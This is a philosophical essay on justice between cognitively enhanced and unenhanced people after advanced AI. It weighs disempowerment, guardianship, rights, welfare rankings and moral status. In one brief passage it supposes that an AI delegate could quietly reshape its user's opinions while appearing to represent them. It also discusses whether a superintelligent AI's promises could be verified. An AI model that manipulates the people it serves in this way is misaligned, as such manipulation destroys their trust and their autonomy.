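Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment portray people as too passive. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but neglect feedback that would slow it down, such as protests, strikes and new laws. People who lose their jobs and status usually look for someone to blame, and they organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers demanded limits on AI, among other things, when they went on strike in 2023. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

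He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's labour protections might soften job losses, China's government could control deployment more tightly, and the United States has so far regulated less. Different outcomes, some of them violent, are therefore more likely than a single worldwide slide into disempowerment.

Expectations about AI can change events before the technology arrives, much as a bank can fail because enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. If enough people expect AI to make them powerless, they may force governments to restrict it while they still have the leverage to do so, which could help prevent the outcome they feared. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development.

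This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable, especially over the next decade or so, when most people will still have jobs, votes and some ability to disrupt things. It is weaker for later periods. The textile workers lost after the government sent thousands of troops against them. The farm labourers did better, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged that threshing machines never returned on the old scale. But farmers still needed those labourers for the rest of the year. People whom nobody needs would have less to bargain with, and would probably get less sympathy from automated police than from human ones.

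Jedlička accepts that suppressing a revolt could entrench the existing order, and that the gradual scenario might continue for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it. He doesn't claim to predict which outcome will occur. Resistance makes the future less certain, since it could protect the unenhanced or give a frightened elite a reason to take away their remaining rights.

### Do equal liberties require equal ability?

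A government might restrict those rights with good intentions. Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes an argument by the philosopher Daniel Wikler that begins with people who have mild intellectual disabilities. Some of them manage well on certain farms but can't cope in a city, because the majority has arranged city life to suit its own abilities. The majority then supervises them for their own protection and takes away some of their rights. So whether someone counts as incompetent depends partly on who designed their surroundings.

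If enhanced people redesigned society to suit themselves, ordinary people might become incompetent in the same way. Everyday contracts might become so complicated that the bus driver could lose her home by agreeing to the wrong one. An enhanced official might then appoint a guardian to manage her money, as courts now do for some people with dementia. Wikler asks whether the enhanced would be within their rights to do this, and answers, "In a word: yes." Hanson asks people who now feel clever enough to run other people's lives whether they would accept the same treatment from enhanced minds.

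*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) argues that classical liberalism sometimes allows competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but does not allow the enhanced to do this to people of normal ability. Competence is a threshold, like the pass mark in a driving test. Someone with a perfect score may be a better driver, but she has no right to take away the licence of someone who only just passed.

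Wikler could reply that more dangerous everyday decisions could raise the standard for competence. Doctors often expect a patient to show more understanding before refusing a life-saving operation than before refusing a minor one. The best answer is probably to keep everyday decisions manageable. A state can require plain contracts, limit what anyone can lose by signing one, and give people time to change their minds. If enhanced people created the danger by redesigning contracts for their own convenience, it seems unfair to restrict everyone else's liberty because of it. An AI adviser could also help the bus driver understand a contract, so she wouldn't need a guardian.

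Wikler's argument also supports less authority for the enhanced than it first appears to. A gain of seven IQ points is much smaller than the differences that already exist between adults with equal rights. Even strongly enhanced people would be less capable than advanced AI, so if a large enough gap in ability justified guardianship, they would need guardians too.

*Epistocratic Paternalism* compares rule by the wise with managing another person's life for her own good. Knowing better isn't enough to justify either, but both might be justified if one side's competence were low enough and the other would do sufficiently better. Those conditions would be a reason to take away the bus driver's vote as well as her control over her money. But voters also have to say what they want, and even a very competent government could easily neglect their wishes if it no longer had to ask.

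### Secure property

A weaker group can enforce a right against a stronger one only if someone strong enough has a reason to help. Competing factions of enhanced people might sometimes help, because each would lose something if another could break the rules freely.

The main hope for property rights is that enhanced owners would want courts strong enough to stop a government from seizing the unenhanced majority's land, because they might worry that their own would be next. But powerful people can protect their own property without protecting everyone's. In the 1830s, the United States drove the Cherokee from their land in Georgia, despite earlier treaties and a Supreme Court ruling in their favour, and gave white settlers secure titles to it. The settlers did not have to fear for their own farms, because the government was taking land from a group they didn't belong to. If the law distinguished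 between enhanced and unenhanced people, a government could likewise take land from the unenhanced without threatening enhanced owners.

Property would be safer if enhanced and unenhanced people held identical shares in the same funds, because it would be hard to take from one group alone. The state would still need courts and police that obeyed the law, and people who could tell whether they did. Even with courts that never fail, the unenhanced share falls to 6 percent in the wealth example. Secure property could protect the bus driver's control over her own life for a long time, but it wouldn't preserve her share in collective decisions.

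### AI delegates

Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates, which would represent their interests and be fast enough to keep up with other AI systems. The bus driver's delegate could read every plan before Parliament, tell her which ones affected her, and find other people with the same objection.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an overview of proposals for good outcomes after advanced AI, describes how delegates might also make large-scale bargaining affordable. Suppose a company wants to build a warehouse that would earn it $6 million but cost 500,000 residents $20 each in noise and lost parkland, or $10 million in total. Few people today would spend an evening fighting the plan to save $20. If delegates could negotiate at a cost of 10 cents per resident, the residents could offer the company $8 million not to build. The company would be $2 million better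 off than if it built, and the residents would save nearly $2 million.

But the residents would have paid $8 million just to keep what they already had. If the law had given them a right to refuse, the company would have needed to offer them at least $10 million, so it would have dropped the plan without being paid. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that this kind of bargaining can be efficient without being fair. Delegates can help people use the rights and money they have, but someone with neither would still have little to offer.

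The bus driver also has to know that her delegate is loyal. It runs on a company's computers, and it may understand her well enough to change her opinions while appearing to represent them. The law could impose a duty of loyalty like a lawyer's, and independent groups could build rival delegates to check one another's advice. An enhanced auditor might catch problems the driver would miss, but may also have separate interests. Delegates would probably help most with collective decisions, provided the unenhanced still had votes and courts when the delegates came into use.

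### The right to leave

Some proposals would let communities live by very different rules, as long as anyone could leave. A community that treated its members badly would lose them. Someone who refused an implant could move to a community that didn't expect its members to have one.

The threat of leaving works well when a ruler needs people. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because so many of its workers were going west. A state that gets its income from machines would lose little if the unenhanced left, and would save the money it paid them. Other countries would have less reason to admit them, since they couldn't contribute much as workers. The right to leave would protect the unenhanced better if their payments followed them, because a poorer country might welcome people with a guaranteed income. But then the first state would have to keep paying people who no longer voted there.

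Someone must also stop powerful communities from trapping their members. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that the body that enforces the right to leave must be able to overrule every community, and that nobody can escape that body's authority. People already live with this problem, since someone who leaves a town is still subject to the law of the state. It would be much more serious if AI made the enforcer too powerful for anyone to remove. The enforcer would also have to decide when to intervene for people who can't leave on their own, such as a child whose parents belong to a community that forbids all contact with outsiders.

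The right to leave mainly protects people's control over their own lives. If the unenhanced move to a place they govern themselves, they may also regain a share in collective decisions, but they would need land, and more powerful neighbours would need a reason to leave it alone.

### A guaranteed separate domain

A more permanent arrangement would reserve a territory for unenhanced people, where they would make the laws and could ban or limit AI. If machines did less of the work there, human labour would become valuable again, and striking would again give workers bargaining power. The residents would be poorer than people outside, but they might have far more influence over their own society.

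India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have long refused contact. The islanders control their own lives, and the far more powerful Indian state protects them with little effort. But they have no say in what India does, and they could do nothing if it changed this policy. A domain for the unenhanced could easily end up in the same position, unless its people kept some control over outside institutions.

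*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* discusses a similar bargain between humanity and superintelligent AI, in which people accept a limited part of the universe and AI gets the rest. It lists several reasons why the AI might agree, including people's current control over its development and its need for a reputation for keeping promises. It also describes a problem with verification, which is that people can't trust an AI's promise unless they can tell what it intends, and if they could tell, they could probably build one that shares their goals and make the bargain unnecessary. Enhanced people would be somewhat easier to deal with, because they might still share courts, families and a history with the unenhanced. But the unenhanced would also need a guarantee from the AI, in case the enhanced later lost control of it.

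Another proposal in the same overview, called Stratified Utopia, would divide space by distance. People who care about families, familiar places and ordinary pleasures would keep Earth and its surroundings, and those with more ambitious goals would get the distant galaxies. In theory, each side could have about 99 percent of what it wants. A civilisation that used the whole output of the Sun would give up only about one two-billionth of that light by leaving Earth its share.

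Granting the unenhanced a domain would mean giving up much more at first, while enhanced people and machines still depended on Earth's land and energy. But the unenhanced would also have the most votes, property and bargaining power to demand one in those early decades. If they waited until granting it took little sacrifice, they might have nothing left to offer in exchange.

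## Judging the outcome by how welfare is shared

Suppose the unenhanced receive their payments permanently. The former bus driver is then better off than she was, and a few people are vastly better off than she is. Whether that outcome is good depends partly on how we weigh one person's gain against another's gain or loss. The usual criteria can give different answers even in an example with only a hundred people.

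In world A, which can stand for the present, everyone has a welfare of 50. In B, ten enhanced people have 500 each and ninety unenhanced people have 55 each. C is the same as B except that the unenhanced have 45 each. In D, everyone has 90.

| World | Welfare of each of ten people | Welfare of each of the other ninety | Total | Sum of square roots | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 707 | 50 |
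| B | 500 | 55 | 9,950 | 891 | 55 |
| C | 500 | 45 | 9,050 | 827 | 45 |
| D | 90 | 90 | 9,000 | 949 | 90 |

The numbers represent how well people's lives go, not what they earn. The philosopher Parfit uses figures the same way in *Equality or Priority?*. Each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit whoever receives it, so going from 99 to 100 helps a person about as much as going from 9 to 10. The benefit might be happiness, better health or a longer life. Parfit doubts that anyone could measure welfare precisely, even in principle, and uses the figures only to show which differences are large.

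### Five ways to rank the worlds

Utilitarians add up everyone's welfare, so they rank the worlds B, C, D, A, from best to worst. C has a slightly higher total than D, although ninety people have half as much welfare in C as in D. Those ninety people have 4,050 fewer units between them in C, and the ten enhanced people have 4,100 more.

This ranking depends on how many people are enhanced. Enhanced people make up a tenth of the people in the table but only 2 percent of the imagined country. At 2 percent, average welfare would be about 64 in B and 54 in C, both well below D's 90. A utilitarian would prefer B to D only if more than about 8 percent of the population were enhanced.

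It also depends on the 500, which money alone would probably not produce. If each doubling of income added five units, doubling the bus driver's income would take her from 50 to 55. Someone with 1,700 times that doubled income, like the enhanced owners in the land example, would have about 109. The total in B would then be about 6,040, far less than in D. A utilitarian who prefers B has to believe that enhancement can do much more for a person than wealth can, perhaps by making life many times longer. Whether enhanced people's interests should also carry greater moral weight is a separate question.

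Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A simple way to reflect this is to take the square root of each person's welfare before adding, so that one more unit counts about three times as much for someone at 50 as for someone at 500. The order becomes D, B, C, A. By this measure, B is only as good as a world in which everyone has 79, although its average is 99.5.

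Even so, C ranks above A, because the enhanced gain ten times as much as the unenhanced lose, and a threefold difference in weight is too small to offset that. A steeper measure would reverse the ranking. If each person's score is minus one divided by their welfare, a unit of welfare counts a hundred times as much at 50 as at 500, and A ranks very slightly above C. Parfit says no formula settles how much priority the worse off should have, so people have to use their judgement. Two prioritarians can therefore disagree about whether C is progress.

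Maximin considers only the worst-off person, which gives the ranking D, B, A, C. The philosopher John Rawls made it the basis of his difference principle, which judges a society's institutions by how well they serve its least advantaged members. He put equal basic liberties ahead of that principle, so he would not have approved of B based on these numbers alone.

B passes the Pareto test when compared with A, but C fails it because ninety people are worse off than in A. The test can't rank B against D, because the enhanced do better in one and the unenhanced do better in the other.

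Finally, some philosophers, including Harry Frankfurt, think that what matters is whether everyone has enough. If 50 is enough, only C fails, and this view gives no reason to prefer D to A. If 60 is enough, only D passes. The verdict depends on the threshold, and nothing in the table supports one level over another.

None of the five criteria ranks A above B. People who accept different criteria can therefore agree that B is no worse than the present but disagree about whether C is better than the present and whether B is better than D.

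### Better than what?

Korinek and Stiglitz compare an innovation with the situation just before it, and by that standard B is a gain for everyone. But the bus driver's country would have changed even without enhancement. Suppose advanced AI alone would have raised everyone to 70, and enhancement lowered the unenhanced to 55 because enhanced people bought up the land and used their influence to keep taxes low. The bus driver would be better off than when she drove a bus, but 15 units worse off than she would have been without enhancement.

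The same comparison can make a seemingly bad world look better. If AI without enhancement would have left everyone at 40, then C is a Pareto improvement on that future, although most people in C have less than they have now.

A third baseline is the best equal future that a country could reach. If that is D, each unenhanced person in B is 35 units below this baseline. Moving from B to D would take 4,100 units from the enhanced and give 3,150 to everyone else, so almost a quarter of the units taken would be lost. A prioritarian who uses square roots would accept that loss, but a utilitarian would not.

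Each baseline suits a different decision. Someone deciding whether to permit enhancement should compare futures with and without it, because growth that AI would have brought anyway is not a reason to permit it. Someone dividing the gains should ask what other divisions are possible. The present is useful for judging how people's lives have changed, but it matters less as time passes, because people born in B have never lived in A. The best possible future, equal or not, would be an even more demanding standard.

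It is easy to misjudge which outcomes are possible, because a country that can't reach D under its present laws might reach it under others. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that taxes, patents and competition law all affect who gains from a technology. They add that where compensating the losers is too costly, a society that gave enough weight to inequality could reasonably count the innovation as a loss.

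People may also refuse a gain they consider unfair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. Many people reject small shares. Korinek and Stiglitz apply the game to innovators and workers who can block a technology. In B, the unenhanced receive 450 of the 4,950 units gained, or 9 percent. If they could veto B, they might well do so, although each would lose 5 units. Vetoing B would be a poor decision if A and B were the only possibilities, but threatening to veto it would be sensible if the enhanced could offer them something closer to D.

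### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Perhaps people would agree more if they didn't know which group they would be in, a condition Rawls called the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi had used much the same idea since the 1950s, but he and Rawls drew opposite conclusions from it (Harsanyi, 1975, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*).

Harsanyi, an economist, gives the person behind the veil an equal chance of being anyone. In B, she has a 10 percent chance of 500 and a 90 percent chance of 55, so her expected welfare is 99.5. It is 90.5 in C, 90 in D and 50 in A. A rational person would choose the world with the highest expected welfare, so Harsanyi concludes that a society should aim for the highest average welfare. Because every world has the same hundred people, ranking them by average welfare gives the utilitarian order.

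Rawls thought people behind the veil would have no evidence for any particular odds and should therefore make the worst possible result as good as it can be. They would choose D. If D were impossible, Harsanyi and Rawls would both choose B. If B were impossible too, Harsanyi would choose C and Rawls would stay in A.

Harsanyi objects that maximin has absurd implications. Someone in New York has a choice between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst result of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin she should take the dull job, however safe the flight is. In another of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under maximin, the doctor should treat the cancer patient. Maximin also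 ranks A above a version of C in which the unenhanced have 49.9, however much the enhanced gain, which is hard to defend as a view about welfare alone.

He adds that nobody can really avoid using odds. A person offered a free $100 bet on whether a candidate will win acts as if the result they pick is at least as likely as the other. Someone who follows maximin likewise acts as if they were almost certain to be the worst-off person.

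For a partial gain, though, that isn't much of an exaggeration. The crash that worries the traveller might happen once in millions of trips, but the worst-off group includes nine people out of ten in C, and would include 98 out of 100 in the imagined country. Rawls also argued that a cautious choice is easier to justify to one's descendants. Harsanyi replies that everyone except the worst-off person could complain of having been sacrificed for that person. In C, most of the descendants would be among the worst off, so most of the complaints would be about a lack of caution.

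Harsanyi's method also changes what the numbers mean, because he infers how much someone values a thing from the risks she would take to get it. If she pays $5 for a one in a thousand chance of $1,000, he infers that $1,000 is worth at least a thousand times as much to her as $5. So for an enhanced life to be worth 500 in his sense, people would have to give up a guaranteed 90 for a 10 percent chance of 500 and a 90 percent chance of 45. Probably few people would take that gamble with their whole life. If they refused, Harsanyi would conclude that the enhanced life was worth less than 500 to them, and C would fall below D. His method therefore already allows for some of the caution that makes maximin attractive.

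The remaining disagreement is about morality more than about rational choice. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Harsanyi's equal odds express an ideal of impersonality, in which everyone's welfare goes into one sum, while Rawls wanted to represent autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* criticises the philosopher Lara Buchak, who thinks people behind the veil could use information that supports equal odds without becoming partial. The article doesn't set out to defend Rawls, but its criticism relies on his claim that the right principle for regulating something depends on what kind of thing it is. A person who loses a gamble at least had a chance of winning, but the unenhanced in C are different people from the winners and never had that chance.

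### Would it help to take the gains away?

Some gains from enhancement, such as a perfect memory or a three-hundred-year lifespan, can't be transferred to other people. The only equal alternative to B might then be a world in which everyone has a welfare level of 55.

Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that this world is in one way better than B, even though ten people lose 445 units each and no one gains. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection. In his example, if it is bad in itself that some people can see and others can't, then blinding the sighted would be in one way an improvement even if it helped nobody, which many people find impossible to believe.

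Egalitarians can answer that they also care about welfare and so would never want the levelling to happen. Parfit (2012) thinks this misses the point, because a moral theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse. If nothing about the loss is good, it isn't enough for the theory to condemn the loss overall.

Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. Elsewhere he asks whether it would be bad if the worst murderers had better lives than the kindest saints. Many people think it would, even if nobody would benefit from a different arrangement. If they are right, an outcome can be worse in some respect without being worse for anyone, and inequality might be an example. But people may object to the murderers' good fortune because they believe murderers deserve to suffer, and enhanced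 people have done nothing comparable.

Another way to avoid the levelling-down objection is to object to inequality only when it results from people acting unjustly. On this view, nothing is wrong when nature gives one child a better memory than another, but a law or a price that keeps the daughter from getting an implant may wrong her. Removing other people's implants would not correct that wrong. Prioritarians also avoid the objection, because they don't compare people with each other. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitudes, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. *Why Levelling Down could be Worse for Prioritarianism than for Egalitarianism* (2008) disputes that prioritarians have the advantage here. On the square-root measure, at least, prioritarians have no reason to welcome the loss, since levelling B down to 55 lowers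 the score from 891 to 742.

Parfit also imagines two halves of the world that don't know of each other, one much better off than the other. Their inequality can't cause envy or give anyone power. If the enhanced left for a distant galaxy and no one on Earth heard from them again, it is hard to see why their 500 would make the bus driver's 55 any worse. It could matter a great deal if they stayed and sat on her committees. Much of what people dislike about B is probably how the two groups would live together, which the table doesn't show.

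### Living together as equals

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) argues that equality is mainly a relationship between people. Equals can take part in decisions, owe each other a hearing and a justification, and don't have to grovel to get what they are entitled to. How goods are distributed matters because it can support or destroy these relationships.

She criticises luck egalitarianism, the view that justice should remove disadvantages that people did nothing to bring about. *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), Richard Arneson's reply to her, describes the luck egalitarian ideal as a society whose only inequalities result from voluntary choices or from faults for which people are responsible. A luck egalitarian would compensate the bus driver, who was born too early for an implant, and her daughter, if she is poor through no fault of her own, but not the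 neighbour who could have had an implant and refused.

Anderson thinks this is wrong about the neighbour. If people without implants could no longer use a bank or speak at a public meeting, he would have lost his standing as a citizen, and it would not matter that he had made a choice. She also worries that compensation can insult the people it helps. A state that paid the bus driver because her mind was inferior would insult her. If it paid her the same amount because she was a citizen with an equal claim on the country's wealth, it would not, although her welfare might be 55 either way.

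Anderson requires that people have enough to stand as equals, which doesn't mean equal abilities, though in some matters, such as votes, they need exactly the same. In the United States, an equal citizen has to be able to read English but doesn't need a doctorate in literature. This gives a better reason for setting a threshold than the table does, but the threshold can rise. In a country where public business required several languages, an equal citizen might have to know them all. If enhanced people redesigned public life so that only they could follow it, someone whose welfare had risen from 50 to 55 could fall below the threshold without losing anything. The country could prevent this by keeping its public business understandable, which would probably cost less than enhancing everyone.

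Anderson writes that "private satisfactions cannot make up for public oppression," so a comfortable income would not be enough. She thinks a remedy should match the injustice. In her view, a country that shut the unenhanced out of its courts could not make up for it by doubling their payments.

Even if nobody is excluded, the relationship between enhanced and unenhanced people might become unequal. Threet observes in *Relational Egalitarianism and Emergent Social Inequalities* that admired people often get more credibility, and with it more influence, without anyone intending it. If the enhanced doctor on a town council is usually right, her neighbours may stop arguing with her even about matters she has no special knowledge of, such as whether to keep the library open. The state can't do much about this without telling people whom to admire. It can give every side of a dispute good advice,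 but even then Anderson's ideal would probably never be fully achieved between groups with very different abilities.

### Does kindness make unchecked power acceptable?

Suppose everyone in the bus driver's country has a welfare of 90, as in D, but no court or vote can constrain an enhanced council. The council could stop her payment, move her to another town or close the hall where her choir sings. It has never done anything like this, and she isn't worried.

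Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, would say that the council dominates her. A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere at will in her important choices, whether or not they ever use it. The idea goes back to the Roman view of slavery, in which a slave with an indulgent master was still a slave. Pettit's modern example is a worker who can speak about politics only because his employer, who could sack him for it, lets him. To be free, people need enough protection to look others in the eye without having good reason to fear them or defer to them.

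Pettit contrasts domination with what the philosopher Niko Kolodny calls subordination, which means standing below another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit reads him, subordination exists only if the people involved register it. Members of the council could presumably end it by not using or endorsing their superior power, but they would still dominate the bus driver because they could change their minds. Kolodny also thinks a person can be subordinate only to other people, so if she were under the power of a company, Pettit's complaint would apply but Kolodny's wouldn't.

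The strongest argument for the council is that she has lost nothing she could notice. If she felt afraid or humiliated, her welfare would be lower than 90. If the council never interferes, she can do everything a citizen with enforceable rights can do. Giving the public a veto might make her worse off, for instance if frightened voters blocked a vaccine. And enough citizens acting together could overturn any constitution, so if the mere ability to interfere were a wrong, everyone would always be wronged.

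This last point is weaker than it looks. The council could act against her after a single meeting, while citizens could do so only if millions of them agreed. Pettit also doesn't require absolute protection, and he allows that strong social norms can sometimes restrain powerful people as effectively as a law can.

The best answer on her behalf starts from the promise that the council will never interfere. If a court or rival body would stop the council from breaking that promise, its power is checked, and she is no longer in the situation described. If only its good character holds it back, she and her grandchildren have to remain people it wants to indulge. The council also decides what counts as kindness. It might close the choir because singing makes some members anxious, sincerely believe this helped them, and never learn it was wrong because nobody could make it listen.

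So she does have a complaint, even with a welfare of 90. That doesn't mean she should trade her situation for world A with full legal rights, since 40 units of welfare is a lot to give up. But if two futures gave her the same welfare, the one with enforceable rights would be better, and most people would probably give up at least a little welfare to have those rights.

Someone who cares only about welfare also has a reason to want those rights. If the council has a 1 percent chance each year of turning unkind, it has about a 37 percent chance of staying kind for a century. If turning unkind would leave people's welfare at 20 permanently, the expected welfare of someone living there in a hundred years would be about 46, which is lower than in A.

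## Whether enhanced people's interests count for more

In the four-world table, a unit of welfare had the same value whether an enhanced or an unenhanced person received it, except that prioritarians give extra weight to the worse off. Some philosophers think enhanced people's interests might count for more than unenhanced people's. If so, a very unequal division could be easier to justify than it seems.

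Suppose the state can give some spare energy to either the former bus driver or an enhanced man who lives as an upload. One argument for choosing him is that he has a higher moral status, so the same benefit matters more when he gets it. Another is that he would gain more welfare from the energy than she would. He might also use it to run copies of himself, in which case the state is choosing between one person and many.

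These advantages multiply. Suppose the energy would support a thousand copies, each would gain ten times as much welfare as the bus driver, and their status makes each unit of that welfare count 1.1 times as much as hers. Their combined claim is then 11,000 times as strong as hers, or 10,000 times if status makes no difference. So even if all persons have equal status, it doesn't follow that she should get an equal share.

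### Is there a status above that of persons?

A being's moral status determines whether its interests count and affects how much. Most people think a dog has some moral status and a person has more. Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that no being can have a higher moral status than a person. On the view he prefers, someone is a person if she can act for reasons, hold others to account and be held to account herself. Once she can do these things, doing them better doesn't raise her status. Adults already differ greatly in how well they reason, yet few people think those who reason better have a higher moral status.

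Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies with a distinction he takes from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Above a strong threshold, no improvement changes a being's status, while above a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. A language school uses a weak threshold when it puts students with rather different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class but moves much better ones up. If all the differences among today's adults are moderate, as they might be, the equality we see between them fits either kind of threshold, and Buchanan's evidence couldn't settle which is right.

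McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagines "supra-persons", whose mental abilities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the most advanced animals. He notes that few people think it is always wrong to kill an innocent person. Suppose everyone agreed that killing one would be permissible if it were the only way to stop about a thousand others from being murdered. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons could be enough to justify killing an ordinary person, but that killing a supra-person might be permissible only to save 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

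On these figures, a supra-person counts for about 1.05 to 2 ordinary people. But McMahan also assumes that supra-persons would live much longer and be capable of more welfare, so part of the difference may come from how much each victim would lose. A clearer test of status would compare an ordinary person and a supra-person who each had ten equally good years left. In that case, it is much harder to see why the supra-person's death would be worse.

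McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of the same abilities would not raise anyone's moral status. But he adds that enhancement might produce a new ability, as human self-awareness developed from simpler abilities in animals. His examples are a kind of free will that people may only think they have, and the ability to experience another person's mental states directly while still reflecting on them as oneself. He finds it suspiciously convenient that moral status should have a single threshold with every human being above it. He concedes that his speculations prove nothing.

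Agar thinks a higher moral status probably exists, even though nobody can describe it. If it depends on a form of reasoning that ordinary people lack, they wouldn't fully understand what qualifies someone for it. Rocks, animals and persons already have three levels of status, with rocks at zero, so he expects a fourth somewhere in the vast range of possible minds above ours. He would trust sincere enhanced people to recognise it, as he trusts mathematicians who tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1.

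This is weak evidence. A child gains legal rights at several ages, but it doesn't follow that an adult will get a second vote at sixty. Mathematicians also have nothing to gain from the value of 0.999 recurring, whereas enhanced people would gain a great deal from a higher status. They could be sincere and still be biased, as many aristocrats were. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that anyone who bases status on respect for persons must accept a higher status for radically enhanced people. That follows only if status depends on how well someone reasons, and Buchanan denies that it does once she can reason at all.

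McMahan's argument makes a higher status hard to rule out, but the techniques described so far would not produce a gap nearly as large as the one he imagines. An upload would begin with the same mind as the original person, so being made of different material would not give it a higher status. A difference of seven IQ points would be too small to matter, as with guardianship. If advanced AI had any moral status, it might have a stronger claim to higher status than enhanced people.

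### What a higher status would permit

On McMahan's figures, a higher status for others would hardly ever affect the bus driver. If the number of lives needed to justify killing her fell from 1,000 to 900, she would be less safe only when her death could save between 900 and 1,000 supra-persons, which might never happen.

Agar fears something much worse, that supra-persons might be morally justified in experimenting on ordinary people. People accept that a government may sacrifice a few workers to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town, but they don't accept lethal medical experiments on people, however useful the results. People may have this protection because they can reason, in which case the bus driver would keep it whoever else existed, or only because no one around them has a higher status. Agar thinks the second is more likely, since people already experiment on monkeys to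 treat human diseases. The bus driver might then lose her protection if supra-persons existed, so he concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating them.

It would be odd if a person could lose her protection because someone was born on the other side of the country, although nothing about her had changed. What people do to monkeys is poor evidence of what morality permits. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, points out that people often mistreat animals, while Agar assumes supra-persons would never mistreat anyone. The right comparison is a world where people treated monkeys only as they should. In that world, if morality required full compensation for any harm, monkeys might be no worse off for having people around.

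Douglas adds that the harm to ordinary people might be outweighed even if nobody compensated them. In Douglas's example, an observer of a world with animals but no people can add people with fulfilling lives, though this would do the animals some harm, and it isn't obvious that the observer should refuse. This reply depends on whether creating good lives can justify harming those who already exist, which philosophers also dispute when the new lives are copies.

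Exclusion from politics is a more realistic danger than lethal experiments. Douglas (2015) notes in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* that adults run political institutions that young children and some people with cognitive disabilities can't take part in. Greatly enhanced people might claim a similar right to set up institutions too complicated for the bus driver. But most children will be able to take part when they grow up, whereas the enhanced would permanently take away a say the bus driver already had.

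Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, rejects Buchanan's response to these worries but argues that the overall distribution of protection from harm need not get worse, even if unenhanced people lose some protection. If most people were enhanced, for instance, most might end up better protected. That could make the change acceptable overall, even though the bus driver would be less safe.

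### Getting more welfare from the same resources

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that something like it could exist. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is far better than any human at turning resources into welfare, and use a separate term, "super-patient", for a being with superhuman moral status. They mostly discuss minds that run on computers, but note that enhanced or uploaded people might share some of these advantages.

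Such a mind could need few resources to run, since it would need no food, house or medicine. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps a person alive for a month keeps ten digital minds going for a year, which gives 120 months of life instead of one. A digital mind could also think thousands of times faster than a person, fitting thousands of years of experience into one year. Extra speed requires extra hardware, so it doesn't by itself reduce the resources needed for each year of experience. But it lets a single mind keep benefiting from more resources long after another house or holiday would have stopped improving the bus driver's life.

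Engineers might also design minds that feel more pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much to its reproduction. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, but a designed mind need not share that imbalance. If welfare means getting what one wants, engineers could raise it by giving a mind desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist, though many people would deny that satisfying such a wish makes a life go well. If welfare includes knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds might surpass humans at those too. The possibility of super-beneficiaries therefore doesn't depend on a single theory of welfare.

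It is less clear that an existing person could become one. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radically changing a human mind might destroy the person's identity.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the original paper does not distinguish one mind that benefits enormously from many minds whose combined benefit is enormous. The objection matters for prioritarians. Suppose some resource would raise either the bus driver's welfare from 55 to 65 or an enhanced person's from 500 to 520. A utilitarian would give it to the enhanced person, who would gain 20 units to the bus driver's 10. A prioritarian using the square-root measure would give it to the bus driver, whose gain counts as 0.65, compared with 0.44 for the enhanced person.

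Suppose the resource would instead raise ten poor copies from 20 to 22 each. They also gain 20 units in total, but their combined gain on the square-root measure is 2.2, so a prioritarian gives it to them. Prioritarians can therefore refuse to give everything to one very happy mind, but they would find it much harder to turn down the claims of many poor ones.

### A small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries.

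| Policy | Humans' share | Super-beneficiaries' share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 100% | 0% |
| Everything to the new minds | 0% | 100% |
| Mixed | 0.01% | 99.99% |

A utilitarian who wants the greatest total welfare would prefer to give everything to the new minds. By that standard, a mixed policy that gives humans one ten-thousandth of the resources and the new minds the rest is about 99.99 percent as good. Shulman and Bostrom think that from an ordinary human point of view, the mixed policy may also be more than 90 percent as good as giving everything to humans, because they assume digital minds will make the world so rich that even a tiny share would be an enormous fortune.

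A side with an even chance of getting everything could expect only about half of the best result by its own standard. The mixed policy would give both sides far more than that without a fight. It also protects against moral error, since people who think the new minds should have everything might be wrong.

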